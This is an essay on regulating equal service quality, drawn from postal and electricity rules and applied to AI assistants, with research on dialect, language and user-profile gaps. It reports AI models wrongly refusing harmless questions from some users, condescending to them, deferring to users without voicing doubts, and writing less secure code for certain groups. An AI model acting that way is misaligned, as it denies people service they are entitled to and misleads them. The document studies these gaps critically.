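American law uses a general ban on discrimination rather than a local target. Section 403(c) of Title 39 of the U.S. Code forbids the Postal Service from making "any undue or unreasonable discrimination among users of the mails" or giving any user an undue preference. The ban covers services as well as prices. Another section requires the Postal Service to provide effective and regular service to rural areas and small towns where post offices don't cover their costs.

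The Postal Service sets its own service standards, which are the number of days a letter should take between two places. For ordinary letters within the mainland, they run from one to five days, depending mostly on distance. The Postal Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, hears complaints and reviews performance. When the Postal Service plans a nationwide change in service, it must ask the Commission for an opinion, which it doesn't have to follow.

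In 2024 the Postal Service began changing how trucks serve distant post offices, one region at a time. Previously, one truck brought mail in the morning and another collected outgoing mail in the evening. The Postal Service dropped the evening trip at post offices more than about 50 miles from a regional processing centre. The morning truck now takes away the previous day's letters, so a letter posted at noon stays at the post office overnight. The Postal Service argued that it was paying for long trips by nearly empty trucks, and expected its wider reorganisation to save at least $36 billion over ten years.

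In January 2025 the Commission advised against proceeding as planned. It concluded that the changes would disproportionately harm rural communities and that the expected savings were doubtful. The Postal Service went ahead, and the new service standards it introduced in April and July 2025 allow extra time for mail from the affected post offices.

This makes later punctuality figures hard to interpret. If a rural letter that used to take three days now takes four, and its standard has also moved from three days to four, the Postal Service records it as on time in both years. But its sender has lost a day compared with someone who lives near a processing centre. Ofcom lowered its First Class target for everyone and kept a limit on local differences, while the Postal Service wrote a local difference into its standard. Judging the effect of the American change requires actual transit times for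 rural and urban senders separately.

### GameFly and the hand-sorted discs

The most instructive American case was about two companies that mailed rental discs through the Postal Service. Netflix rented films on DVDs, which it sent in thin envelopes for the price of an ordinary letter. GameFly rented video games on similar discs. The Postal Service's letter-sorting machines bend envelopes, which can crack the discs inside.

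Postal workers sorted many of Netflix's returning envelopes by hand instead of by machine to protect the discs. The Postal Service didn't charge Netflix the surcharge for letters that machines can't process. In 2007 its inspector general estimated that handling one DVD company's envelopes by hand had cost $41.9 million over two years.

GameFly couldn't get the same protection at the letter price. It added a protective cardboard insert and posted its games as "flats", the category for large envelopes, which go through different machines. This cost more than twice what Netflix paid per disc. In 2009 GameFly complained to the Commission.

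The Commission applied a test much like the one for telephone companies, and in April 2011 it agreed that the Postal Service had discriminated unduly. Both companies sent and received discs by post and needed to keep them from breaking.

The Commission's first remedy only removed GameFly's charge for the second ounce, which still left it paying about twice the letter price. GameFly went to court, and in *GameFly, Inc. v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw out the order. The court ruled that the Commission, having found discrimination, had to remove all of it or explain why the rest was reasonable, and had done neither. In June 2013 the Commission ordered the Postal Service to charge the same price for discs mailed as letters and as flats.

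The Postal Service offered GameFly and Netflix the same letter service at the same published price. But it handled Netflix's discs carefully, while GameFly's would have faced a serious risk of breaking. GameFly paid higher postage to avoid that risk. Because the difference was in handling, checking the price list alone would not have revealed it.

The final remedy equalised the price but left the handling unchanged. This was easier to enforce than an order on how workers in hundreds of buildings should sort envelopes. It was possible only because GameFly had a safe, more expensive alternative whose price the Commission could cut. The remedy also came four years after the complaint, when film rental was already moving from discs to streaming.

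### Area standards for AI assistants

An AI provider could meet the simplest version of an area standard fairly easily. A regulator might require the assistant to be available 99.9 percent of the time, and to start replying within a certain number of seconds, in every region where the provider sells it. The provider already records availability and response times, and unlike a postal operator, it doesn't have to travel to each customer. Some places, such as those with poor internet connections, would still be harder to serve, and the regulator would have to decide how much of the delay is the provider's responsibility.

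Dividing users by area makes less sense when the concern is the quality of an assistant's answers, because neighbours who share a postal worker may write to the assistant in different languages. A standard for accuracy might therefore set a target for each language. As with a national average, a provider could meet an overall target while doing badly in languages that few of its customers use.

The British experience suggests two precautions. First, a regulator that exempts the hardest languages from the main target should set a lower target for them, or they will have no protection. Second, it should test small languages more heavily than their share of use. Light testing leaves a wide margin of error, and if the regulator gives the provider the benefit of that margin, the rule will be weakest for the groups it is supposed to protect.

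The GameFly problem could arise among businesses that buy access through an API. Two companies might pay the same published price for the same model, while the provider quietly reserves computing capacity for one and leaves the other's requests to queue at busy times. The second company could buy a more expensive service tier to get the reliability its rival receives at the basic price. The provider might have a good defence, such as that the rival is a large customer whose steady demand makes reserved capacity cheap to supply. GameFly could find out that postal workers were sorting its rival's envelopes by hand, whereas an AI provider's customer can measure its own delays but can't see how the provider handles anyone else's requests.

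## Electricity rules: a minimum for each customer

Electricity regulators measure reliability mainly with two averages. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the average number of minutes a customer spends without power in a year. The System Average Interruption Frequency Index (SAIFI) is the average number of times a customer loses power in a year. A company calculates SAIDI by multiplying the length of each power cut by the number of customers affected, adding up the results and dividing by its total number of customers. It calculates SAIFI by adding up the number of customers affected by each cut and dividing by the same total.

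Suppose 990 of a company's 1,000 customers each lose power for 10 minutes in a year, and the other ten, at the end of a line in the hills, each lose it for 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. Altogether the customers lose 39,900 minutes, so SAIDI, the average per customer, is 39.9 minutes, which doesn't match any customer's actual total. If each customer had only one power cut, SAIFI is exactly 1, which doesn't show that ten of them went 50 hours without power.

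Averages also affect which repairs come first. If a line serving 990 customers and a line serving ten fail together, restoring the larger one an hour sooner takes 59.4 minutes off SAIDI, while restoring the smaller one an hour sooner takes off 0.6. Repairing the larger line first is sensible because it helps more people, but the same ten customers will come last every time. A local target like Royal Mail's might not help them either, if everyone else in their area has an excellent supply.

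### The incentive on average interruptions

In Great Britain, regional monopolies own the local electricity wires. Ofgem, the energy regulator, rewards or penalises them through its Interruptions Incentive Scheme, which uses British versions of SAIFI and SAIDI. Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026), which covers the five years from April 2028, credits the scheme with sustained improvements in both averages. To calculate the incentive, Ofgem will value undelivered electricity at £24,040 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, if a household would have used half a kilowatt-hour during an hour's power cut, the cut costs about £12.

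The scheme excludes cuts shorter than three minutes and cuts caused by severe weather that leads to more than eight times the usual daily number of faults on higher-voltage lines. During those storms, the payments described below are the main financial pressure on companies to reconnect people. Ofgem is considering raising the threshold to thirteen times the usual number, because it expects severe storms to become more common. It also accepts that averages can hide the effect of long or repeated cuts on the customers who have them, and it has separate rules for this group.

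### Payments after a long power cut

The guaranteed standards entitle each customer to a payment when a power cut lasts too long. Ofgem's *Adjustments to the Guaranteed Standards of Performance prescribed sums* (2026) updated the amounts for inflation, and SSEN's *The Guaranteed Standards of Performance Customer Payment Scheme* (2026), a network company's guide for customers, explains how they work. These amounts apply from April 2026:

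| Situation | Time limit | First payment | Further payments | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 12 hours | £100 (£195 for businesses) | £45 per 12 hours | None |
| Normal weather, one incident affecting 5,000 or more premises | 24 hours | £100 (£195 for businesses) | £45 per 12 hours | £400 |
| Storm with 8 to 13 times the usual faults | 24 hours | £90 | £45 per 6 hours | £2,235 |
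| Storm with 13 or more times the usual faults | 48 hours | £90 | £45 per 6 hours | £2,235 |

In normal weather, each of the ten households in the hills would receive £235 for its 50 hours without power. It would receive £270 in the less severe category of storm, because the further payments come more often, and only £90 in the more severe category. The payment doesn't depend on the customer's losses, so a family that had to throw out a freezer full of food gets the same as one that was away on holiday. Customers keep any other legal remedy they have.

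Companies must make most of these payments automatically, usually within ten working days, because many people wouldn't know they could claim. If they pay late, they owe another £40. But customers with frequent power cuts have to do more to get a separate £100 payment, which is owed to those who lose power for at least three hours on four or more occasions in a year. They must claim it by the end of June and list the dates because, as SSEN explains, the companies' systems can't readily identify who qualifies.

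The time limits also restart if the power comes back and then fails again, according to National Grid's *Standards of Performance*, another network company's guide. A household that loses power for 23 hours in a storm, gets it back for ten minutes and then loses it again may have to wait another full day before it qualifies. Italy avoids much of this problem by treating two cuts less than an hour apart as one and adding their lengths together.

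Companies can refuse to pay if something beyond their control, such as a locked gate or a flood, prevented a repair, but they must show that they took all reasonable steps. Evoenergy's *Ofgem releases electricity distribution network framework* reports that the regulator ended an exemption for the Scottish Highlands and Islands, so remoteness no longer excuses companies. By contrast, some of the same islands still have no local target for their post.

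In November 2021, Storm Arwen did the worst damage to the electricity system in over 15 years, according to Ofgem's *Statutory consultation on amendments to the Electricity (Standards of Performance) Regulations 2015* (2023), and disrupted power for thousands of customers in northern England and Scotland. Ofgem then reviewed the storm payments. At the current rates, a household reaches the maximum payment after about two weeks without power.

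Any time limit also leaves out some of the people it is meant to help. One network company suggested shortening the limit for normal weather from 12 hours to 10. Ofgem replied that this would mainly help people whose power was off for 10 to 12 hours, while its concern was longer cuts. It is considering a separate incentive for longer cuts. Companies point out that crews sometimes leave the power off longer to make a permanent repair, which spares customers another cut later.

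### Worst-served customers

A payment doesn't fix an unreliable line, so Ofgem also gives companies money to improve supplies to "worst-served customers". Until March 2028, these are people who have at least 12 higher-voltage power cuts of three minutes or more in three years, with at least two in every year. National Grid says this in effect identifies persistently poor circuits, where it then invests. Companies can't keep any of the money they don't spend on this work.

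From April 2028, Ofgem's definition will require only one cut in each year. A village with seven cuts in the first year, four in the second and one in the third doesn't qualify now but will then. Faults on the low-voltage wires that run along individual streets still won't count. Ofgem argues that these are often cheaper to fix and that the incentive on averages already gives companies a reason to fix them. The argument about the incentive is weaker for a street with few houses, because cuts there barely affect the average.

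Citizens Advice wanted to replace the scheme with a national minimum standard of reliability for every customer, covering both high and low voltage. Ofgem agreed that this would in theory be clearer and reduce disparities. It rejected the proposal because companies that exceed the minimum might let their service slip down to it. But the incentive on averages would still penalise a company for doing this, which weakens the objection.

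Instead, each company must publish its own plan for customers who suffer disproportionately from repeated power cuts, and must decide how many cuts are disproportionate. This allows for local conditions, but the same number of cuts could count as a problem in one region and not in another.

### Norway puts a price on lost power

Norway gives electricity companies a financial reason to consider what each power cut costs the people affected. *KILE*, a page by the research institute SINTEF, dates the scheme to 2001. According to *KILE-ordningen* (2025), a fact sheet from the Norwegian regulator RME, the regulator divides customers into six groups, including households, farms and shops. It estimates what a power cut costs each group from their direct losses and from surveys of what they would pay to avoid one.

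The calculation starts from a reference time, which for households is 5 p.m. on a weekday in January, when people need heating and are likely to be cooking dinner. It then adjusts for the month, day and hour of the power cut, and for whether the company gave notice. A planned cut at 10 a.m. in June therefore costs the company much less than an unexpected one of the same length on a winter evening.

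The regulator treats the total as one of the company's costs when it sets the company's permitted income. A company with unusually high outage costs can collect less from its customers. This gives it a reason to improve the network whenever doing so costs less than the outages it is likely to prevent.

RME says the scheme does not aim to prevent every power cut, because that would cost society far too much. The result can be efficient but very unequal. Under this formula, a second line to ten remote cabins may never be worth its cost, however often the first one fails. The scheme also does not compensate the customers who lose power, because any reduction in charges goes to all the company's customers. Norway therefore has a separate guarantee. Customers can claim compensation after 12 hours without power, according to Energifakta Norge's *Regulation of grid operations*.

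### Italy's targets and the problem of density

A village usually needs more wire per customer than a city, and often has no second route for power when a line fails. If equal quality means equal results, a company must spend more on each villager to keep power cuts as rare as in the city. If it means equal effort, the company can spend the same on everyone, and the villagers will have more power cuts.

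ARERA's *Testo integrato della regolazione output-based del servizio di distribuzione dell'energia elettrica* (2023), the Italian regulator's rulebook for 2024 to 2027, forbids companies to discriminate on quality between customers at the same voltage and in similar locations. It sorts municipalities into three classes by population, as a measure of density: more than 50,000 people, between 5,000 and 50,000, and up to 5,000.

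From 2024 to 2026, customers on medium-voltage lines, which typically supply larger users, may have up to six unannounced cuts a year in the largest municipalities, nine in the middle class and ten in the smallest. In 2027 the limit becomes eight everywhere. This is a move towards equal results, made partly by relaxing the limit in the largest municipalities. ARERA has not yet set such limits for individual households, but it sets a single eight-hour limit for restoring power in all three classes.

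Each area's target for average performance depends on its own record. ARERA ranked the areas within each density class by how often customers lost power. The worst third had to reduce power cuts from their 2020 to 2023 average by 10 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. The middle third had to achieve half those reductions, and the best third only had to avoid getting worse. ARERA's press release, *Electricity* (2024), says the purpose is to narrow the differences in quality across the country, after a decade of steady improvement had levelled off.

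This method requires more progress where service is worst, without requiring a mountain village to match Milan immediately. Its weakness is that an area with a poor record starts with an easy target. Suppose one area averages ten power cuts a year and another in the same class averages four. After the required 20 percent reduction, the first may still have eight, twice as many as the second.

### Who has the worst supply

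Rural customers are likely to have longer power cuts, and one network company told Ofgem that long cuts generally happen on parts of the network with few customers. Income and race are harder to assess. Britain defines worst-served customers by the number of power cuts they have, so a list of qualifying circuits can't show whether poorer or minority households are overrepresented. In response to Ofgem's consultation, Citizens Advice and one network company asked for more analysis of who suffers long cuts and where they live.

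Regulators could match outage records to census data to find out whether some groups lose power more than others. Italian companies must already be able to list the individual customers affected by each power cut, and must calculate how many low-voltage customers had one cut in a year, how many had two, and so on. But an hour without power that only annoys some households can endanger people who depend on electricity for medical reasons, so Ofgem plans to give these people more support during power cuts.

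### A minimum for AI assistants

A guaranteed minimum would protect the users who get the worst service from an AI assistant, while still letting the provider charge more for faster service or better models. For example, a regulator might require the provider to credit any subscriber who can't get a reply for four hours. A target for average availability would be weaker, because a provider could reach 99.9 percent while one user in a thousand had no service all year.

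Automatic payments should be easier than in electricity, because a provider can record failed requests for each account, including the repeated short failures that British network companies struggle to trace. The regulator would need to prevent a single successful reply from resetting the measured length of an outage. It would also need an exception for sudden surges in demand, similar to the allowance for storms in electricity, but narrow enough that providers couldn't use it for predictable busy periods. Compensating free users would be harder, since they have no bill to credit.

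Payments are better suited to outages than to bad answers. Power is either on or off, but someone has to judge whether an answer was wrong, and a payment for every mistake would encourage users to provoke mistakes. The worst-served scheme is a better model for answer quality. A regulator could identify groups whose requests repeatedly fail, such as speakers of a particular language, and require the provider to spend money on improving service for them.

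When a language has few speakers, a provider has less text to train on and fewer customers to share the cost, as with a long power line to a small village. A regulator could follow Italy and compare each language with others that have similar resources, while requiring the fastest improvement where service is worst.

Opponents of a wider duty may find a minimum easier to accept because it leaves most decisions to the provider. Supporters may object that the gap between the minimum and the best models will grow if the models improve and the minimum stays the same. In Britain, compensation payments to electricity customers rise with inflation every year, but the 12-hour limit does not change automatically. With a minimum for AI assistants, both the standard and the payment would need regular review.

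## How the quality of AI assistants varies between users

Two people with the same subscription and the same model can get answers of different quality. Researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a system works less well for some people than for others. With AI assistants, the gap can come from a user's dialect, grammar or language, or from personal details the user has shared. Some of these gaps had nearly disappeared from the best models by late 2026, while others were still large.

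### Amazon's Rufus and the missing "is"

Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, has been open to American customers since September 2024. It is narrower than ChatGPT or Claude but works similarly, using a language model that can look up product details and customer reviews. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Rufus serves people equally well in different dialects of English.

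The original questions were ones that Amazon had published as suggestions or as examples of what shoppers ask, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. Software called Multi-VALUE rewrote these Standard American English questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English, using grammatical rules that linguists have recorded for each variety. Each version then appeared in four formats: as written, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and with typing errors as well. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of the six varieties and four formats.

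The researchers entered the prompts by hand and scored the replies. They counted a reply as "unsure" if Rufus asked for clarification or said it had no access to the information. They counted it as incorrect if Rufus stated something false or, when the question was about a particular product, failed to point to the relevant text on the product's page.

Rufus gave unsure answers significantly more often to questions in Indian and Singaporean English than to questions in Standard American English. It gave incorrect answers significantly more often to questions in those two dialects and in African American English. Typing errors widened the gaps because Rufus interpreted misspelled questions better when the grammar was standard.

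Much of the trouble came from questions that left out "is", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do ("this jacket machine washable?"). When a question about a specific product included the verb, Rufus responded incorrectly 6 percent of the time (6 of 108 prompts). When an otherwise identical question left it out, Rufus responded incorrectly 69 percent of the time (25 of 36), searching for other products to sell instead of answering.

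These 144 prompts are variants of very few questions, apparently six, so the exact percentages could change with different questions. The direction of the difference is less doubtful because Rufus repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

Harvey and colleagues caution that because software wrote the dialect prompts, their audit shows that Rufus handles certain sentences badly, but not how often real speakers of those dialects get bad answers. People may avoid dialect grammar when they type to a machine, or use dialect vocabulary that Multi-VALUE doesn't add. The software also left many of the Chicano English prompts unchanged, which may have hidden a gap for that dialect. Rufus was still a test version at the time, so the results may not describe it today.

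### Less fluent English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied people who write English as a second language. They took requests that Chinese speakers had sent to AI assistants, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of skill. One version might have poor spelling but a clear structure, and another the reverse. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 models with freely downloadable weights and had another model grade the replies from one to five.

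One study found that prompts written in better English got better replies. It rated several aspects of each prompt, such as spelling and vocabulary, on a four-point scale. A prompt that scored one point higher on one aspect typically got a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher, while using a model ten times larger raised the reply's score by about 0.21 points. Someone whose English is a point weaker in several respects could therefore lose as much reply quality as they would by using a far smaller model.

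The models tended to match a prompt's poor organisation or limited vocabulary, though they didn't copy users' spelling mistakes. Such matching is unfortunate for people who use an assistant because they find it hard to write a well-organised letter in English.

The result has weaknesses. The grading model agreed only moderately with human graders, and the experiment covered only the first reply, although a real user can ask again. In a second comparison, of prompts with nearly the same meaning, those with better grammar got slightly worse replies. The largest effects came from spelling and punctuation, and from how fully the prompt developed its ideas. Part of the gap may therefore exist because some prompts gave the assistant less information, as in the earlier example of the man who wrote only that his chest hurt.

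A gap can appear even when users write grammatically. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used software to rewrite test questions in the styles of different imagined people, always in correct American English. Accuracy varied with the imagined writer's education and native language. Models did worst on styles with simpler sentences and more words expressing uncertainty. On questions about a short text, different models tended to do badly with the same styles, so switching providers would be unlikely to help.

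### Differences between languages

The gap in performance between languages has narrowed quickly on standard tests of knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers, reports Claude models' scores on multiple-choice exam questions in other languages as a percentage of the same model's score in English. The table compares the figures on the page in October 2025 with Anthropic's figures from November 2026.

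| Language | Claude Opus 4 (2025 page) | Claude Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026 page) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 87.0% |

Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria, had the lowest score on both pages. In 2025 even Opus 4 scored about a fifth lower in Yoruba than in English, while Fable 5.2 scores 1.5 percent lower. The comparison is rough because the two pages use different translated tests and the 2026 models had the longest available time to reason, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large change.

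Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap ones, and they lag further behind in Yoruba than in Spanish. A company that saves money by using a small model therefore saves it disproportionately at the expense of Yoruba speakers, even if it gives the same model to everyone. (Whether providers may reserve better models for people who pay more is a separate question, covered in a later section.)

Independent tests also find small gaps in some settings. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on engineering questions and found that asking in Persian made no overall difference to accuracy. Individual answers changed with the language, but about as many improved as got worse.

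Exam questions are a fairly easy test of equality, because the question contains nearly everything the model needs. Gaps are larger when the assistant has to find information. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day stories on six regional BBC services. Accuracy was 89 to 91 percent in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79 percent in Hindi, which was the worst language for all six chatbots.

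The chatbots understood Hindi well enough, but their mistakes usually came from using the wrong sources. They cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered 10 to 12 percent, based on English sources. Part of the gap arises because BBC Hindi covers more local news, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. But they also did worse in Hindi when Suzgun and colleagues compared stories on the same topic.

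The gap was wider still when the assistant had to carry out a task. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested seven AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agents worked on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and the researchers translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

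Every agent tested did worse in other languages than in English. The gap was 8.8 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4 for a small Qwen model. Giving the models more time to reason barely reduced the gap.

Flaws in the test account for some of this gap. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55 percent of it to real failures by the agents, 35 percent to faulty translation and 10 percent to faulty scoring. If that split holds for Gemini, its real gap is about five points. Real failures often began with a lost grammatical cue. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark a noun as singular or plural, so an agent told to cancel a meeting might cancel several. This is worse than a wrong exam answer because someone has to undo it.

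AI assistants perform worst in languages with little written material online. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages for RWS, a company that sells language services. Each model translated English sentences into another language and back, and judges compared the result with the original. Quality closely followed the language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that developers use for training. English makes up 41 percent of the collection, while Fijian and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, make up about 0.0001 percent each. The gap in quality between common and scarce languages has shrunk with successive models but is still large.

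Averages across several languages hide differences between them. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested models that are now old, such as Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1, and found that all of them did better in English than in African languages on average. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English, but did much worse in Yoruba and Wolof, a language of Senegal.

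Comparing accuracy also misses differences in manner. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a blog post about research that Anthropic published in July 2026, says that Claude tends to challenge users' assumptions in English and Russian but defer to them in Arabic. In Indonesian, it tends to do what the user asks without mentioning its doubts. Some users may prefer that, but if Claude warns an English speaker that an answer is uncertain and doesn't warn an Indonesian speaker, the Indonesian speaker has received worse service, even if the answers are equally accurate.

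### What users say about themselves

An assistant may also respond to facts about the user that have nothing to do with the question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They put a short user biography before each multiple-choice question. In one, a neuroscientist from Boston introduced herself in polished English. In another, a man from a Russian village wrote in broken English about fishing and old cars. The questions came from a set of 1,000 on school science and another of 817 on common misconceptions.

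The most striking result came from biographies that varied only in education and country. Claude got 95.6 percent of the science questions right with no biography. It scored 94.8 percent for a well-educated Iranian and 91.7 percent for an American with little schooling, but only 69.3 percent for an Iranian with little schooling. GPT-4's scores hardly changed in this comparison, so the effect was avoidable even in 2024. Llama 3 did much worse on science with every biography, including the educated American's, so its drop looks more like general distraction than a response to education.

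Claude lost some marks by refusing to answer. Across the main experiments, it refused less educated foreigners 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent when it was given no biography. One science question was about which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs. Claude answered correctly without a biography, but told the Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs. Many of its refusals to less educated users were condescending, and some imitated their broken English.

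The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. But assistants can now remember details from earlier conversations, so a user may reveal similar biographical information without meaning to.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, ran a related test on six models, including two newer versions of Claude. They placed a description of an unrelated person before questions with a single correct answer. The older Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 88 to 60 percent. For example, it wouldn't tell a self-described safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece), on the grounds that it could not help with illegal activities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed, from 92.8 percent without a description to 92.3 percent with one.

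The improvement didn't extend to everything. On biomedical research questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy dropped from 53 to 44 percent when the user seemed to have no connection with medicine. On a set of hard factual questions, its accuracy fell by about half when the description presented the user as very sceptical or very credulous. Neither this experiment nor the 2024 one tested the models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer now.

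Refusals are also uneven. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how often models wrongly refuse harmless requests when the prompt describes a person of a particular race, gender or religion. The description affected how often models refused, though less than the choice of model or task did. Newer model families generally refused less, but newer versions of Google's Gemma refused more than older ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that each new version will treat people more equally than the last.

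### Names and politics

Assistants' answers appear to vary much less with a user's name than with a biography, which contains more information about the user. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different names. It found no difference in overall quality between names that suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. Fewer than 1 percent of the differences in answers reflected a harmful stereotype, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than its successors. Akpinar and colleagues note that these were mainly gender stereotypes in open-ended creative tasks. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had access to real conversations, which outside researchers rarely have.

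Political associations can matter more. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that 19 percent of the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, had security flaws when the prompt had no political context. The figure was 27 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

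CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have had the side effect of making it write bad code for these groups. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had intended this effect. The result may not apply to the newer models DeepSeek has since released. The case still shows why hidden differences in quality can be worse than refusals. A customer can respond to a refusal by going elsewhere, but may install insecure code without realizing it is insecure.

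### Where the gaps come from

The amount of training text explains much of the difference in answer quality between languages, but it doesn't explain why a model answers a question for one English speaker and refuses it for another.

One possible reason is that developers filter out text that looks hateful or obscene before training. Harvey and colleagues cite research showing that automatic filters wrongly flag a disproportionate amount of text written by or about minorities. The model is then trained on less African American English and becomes worse at interpreting it, so a step meant to protect minorities can give them worse service. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers' values shape what they count as good-quality text.

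After this first stage, developers usually train the model on people's judgements of which answers are better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two ways this could harm less educated users. Raters who don't know a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach the model to tell people what they probably already believe. Raters may also penalise misleading answers, which would teach the model to say nothing to someone who seems likely to misunderstand. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

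Safeguards against misuse add to the problem when they react to who is asking as well as what they want, as with the safecracker's question about Greece. An assistant that uses web search can also serve some users worse than others even if its model treats everyone alike, as happened with the Hindi news.

These causes are hard to separate from outside a company, and perhaps from inside one. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers still know little about how particular development choices lead to unequal results. They also doubt that carefully selecting the training data would be enough to ensure fairness. If they are right, a regulator would do better to require tests of the finished assistant than to prescribe its training data.

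### Which gaps a provider could close cheaply

If an assistant already gives the right answer to some users, it has the knowledge, and the provider only has to fix whatever keeps other users from getting the same answer. Amazon's Rufus could find out whether a jacket was machine washable when the question included "is". Harvey and colleagues think that training Rufus on this one grammatical pattern, the omission of "is", could greatly improve its service to speakers of African American and Singaporean English. Amazon could generate the training sentences with the same kind of software the researchers used.

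A short instruction can also reduce some of the effects of personal descriptions, though how well it works depends on the model. Akpinar and colleagues added a standing instruction to answer questions objectively and accurately. It reduced the change in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the hard factual questions caused by an unrelated description from 22 percent to 0.3 percent. For the older Claude 3 Sonnet, the change only fell from 89 to 58 percent.

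The Hindi news gap lies in between. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of journalism, so the information exists. To close the gap, a provider would have to improve its search system to find local sources and rank them higher. That requires engineering and perhaps agreements with publishers, but no new knowledge of Hindi.

Dzongkha is different because most of the text a model would need has never been written, or at least never put online. A provider would have to pay people to write, translate and check that text for a language with few potential customers. Some languages also cost more to process per sentence, which a later section covers.

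Scarce data is less of a fixed limit than it seemed in 2025. Claude's score in Yoruba rose from 79 to 98.5 percent of its English score within about a year, without any legal duty. An opponent of a duty can reasonably say that ordinary competition is closing the gaps faster than a regulator could write a rule. A supporter can answer that Anthropic publishes results for 15 languages, which include Yoruba but not Dzongkha. Despite the better exam scores, agents still did worse in every other language than in English.

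## Which AI companies a duty would bind

American telephone law applied its general ban on unreasonable discrimination to every common carrier, but its parity rule only to incumbents. Two early 2026 proposals for AI companies differ in much the same way. A draft statute from Vanderbilt University would bind every company that offers a large model, while a proposal called Neutral Inference would bind only companies with power over the businesses that build on their models.

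### The Vanderbilt draft

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) offers sample text for a federal law modelled on section 202 of the Communications Act. The law would forbid model providers to discriminate unreasonably among similarly situated customers in price, speed, usage limits, reliability or access to particular model versions.

The draft also borrows from the parity rule by covering customers that the provider owns, invests in or has a partnership with. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others. Under the draft, OpenAI couldn't give Harvey faster service than a competing legal software company that bought the same access.

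Ramzanali and Rajan intend to cover a provider's own products, but the wording protects "customers", and a product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, isn't a customer of Anthropic. Congress would need to add a comparison with the provider's own service, as in the telephone parity rule.

The draft separately bans several practices:

- selling access to a model only in a bundle with a product that isn't needed to provide it;
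- giving affiliated companies priority when computing capacity is short;
- charging customers for switching to another model or for using several at once;
- using confidential information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The second of these has already happened one level down the supply chain, in cloud computing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, found that a large cloud company had given its partner, a model provider, priority over a startup in access to scarce chips.

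Providers would also have to publish their prices and discounts, their reasons for refusing service, and their policies on quality, including who gets priority. They could still charge more for better service, and could refuse to serve foreign adversaries and companies under sanctions.

The draft sets no minimum company size. It defines a foundation model, its term for a large general-purpose model, as any AI component that uses computational or statistical techniques to produce outputs from inputs. Read literally, that includes a two-person company's spam filter. The definition probably needs tightening, but the lack of a size threshold is deliberate. Ramzanali told the Senate that the rule should apply to every provider that both supplies startups and competes with them, "regardless of which company happens to be ahead". An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would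 instead have had federal agencies designate the platforms it covered. A universal rule avoids years of litigation over who is dominant, but it also burdens companies that have no power over others.

### The Windsurf case

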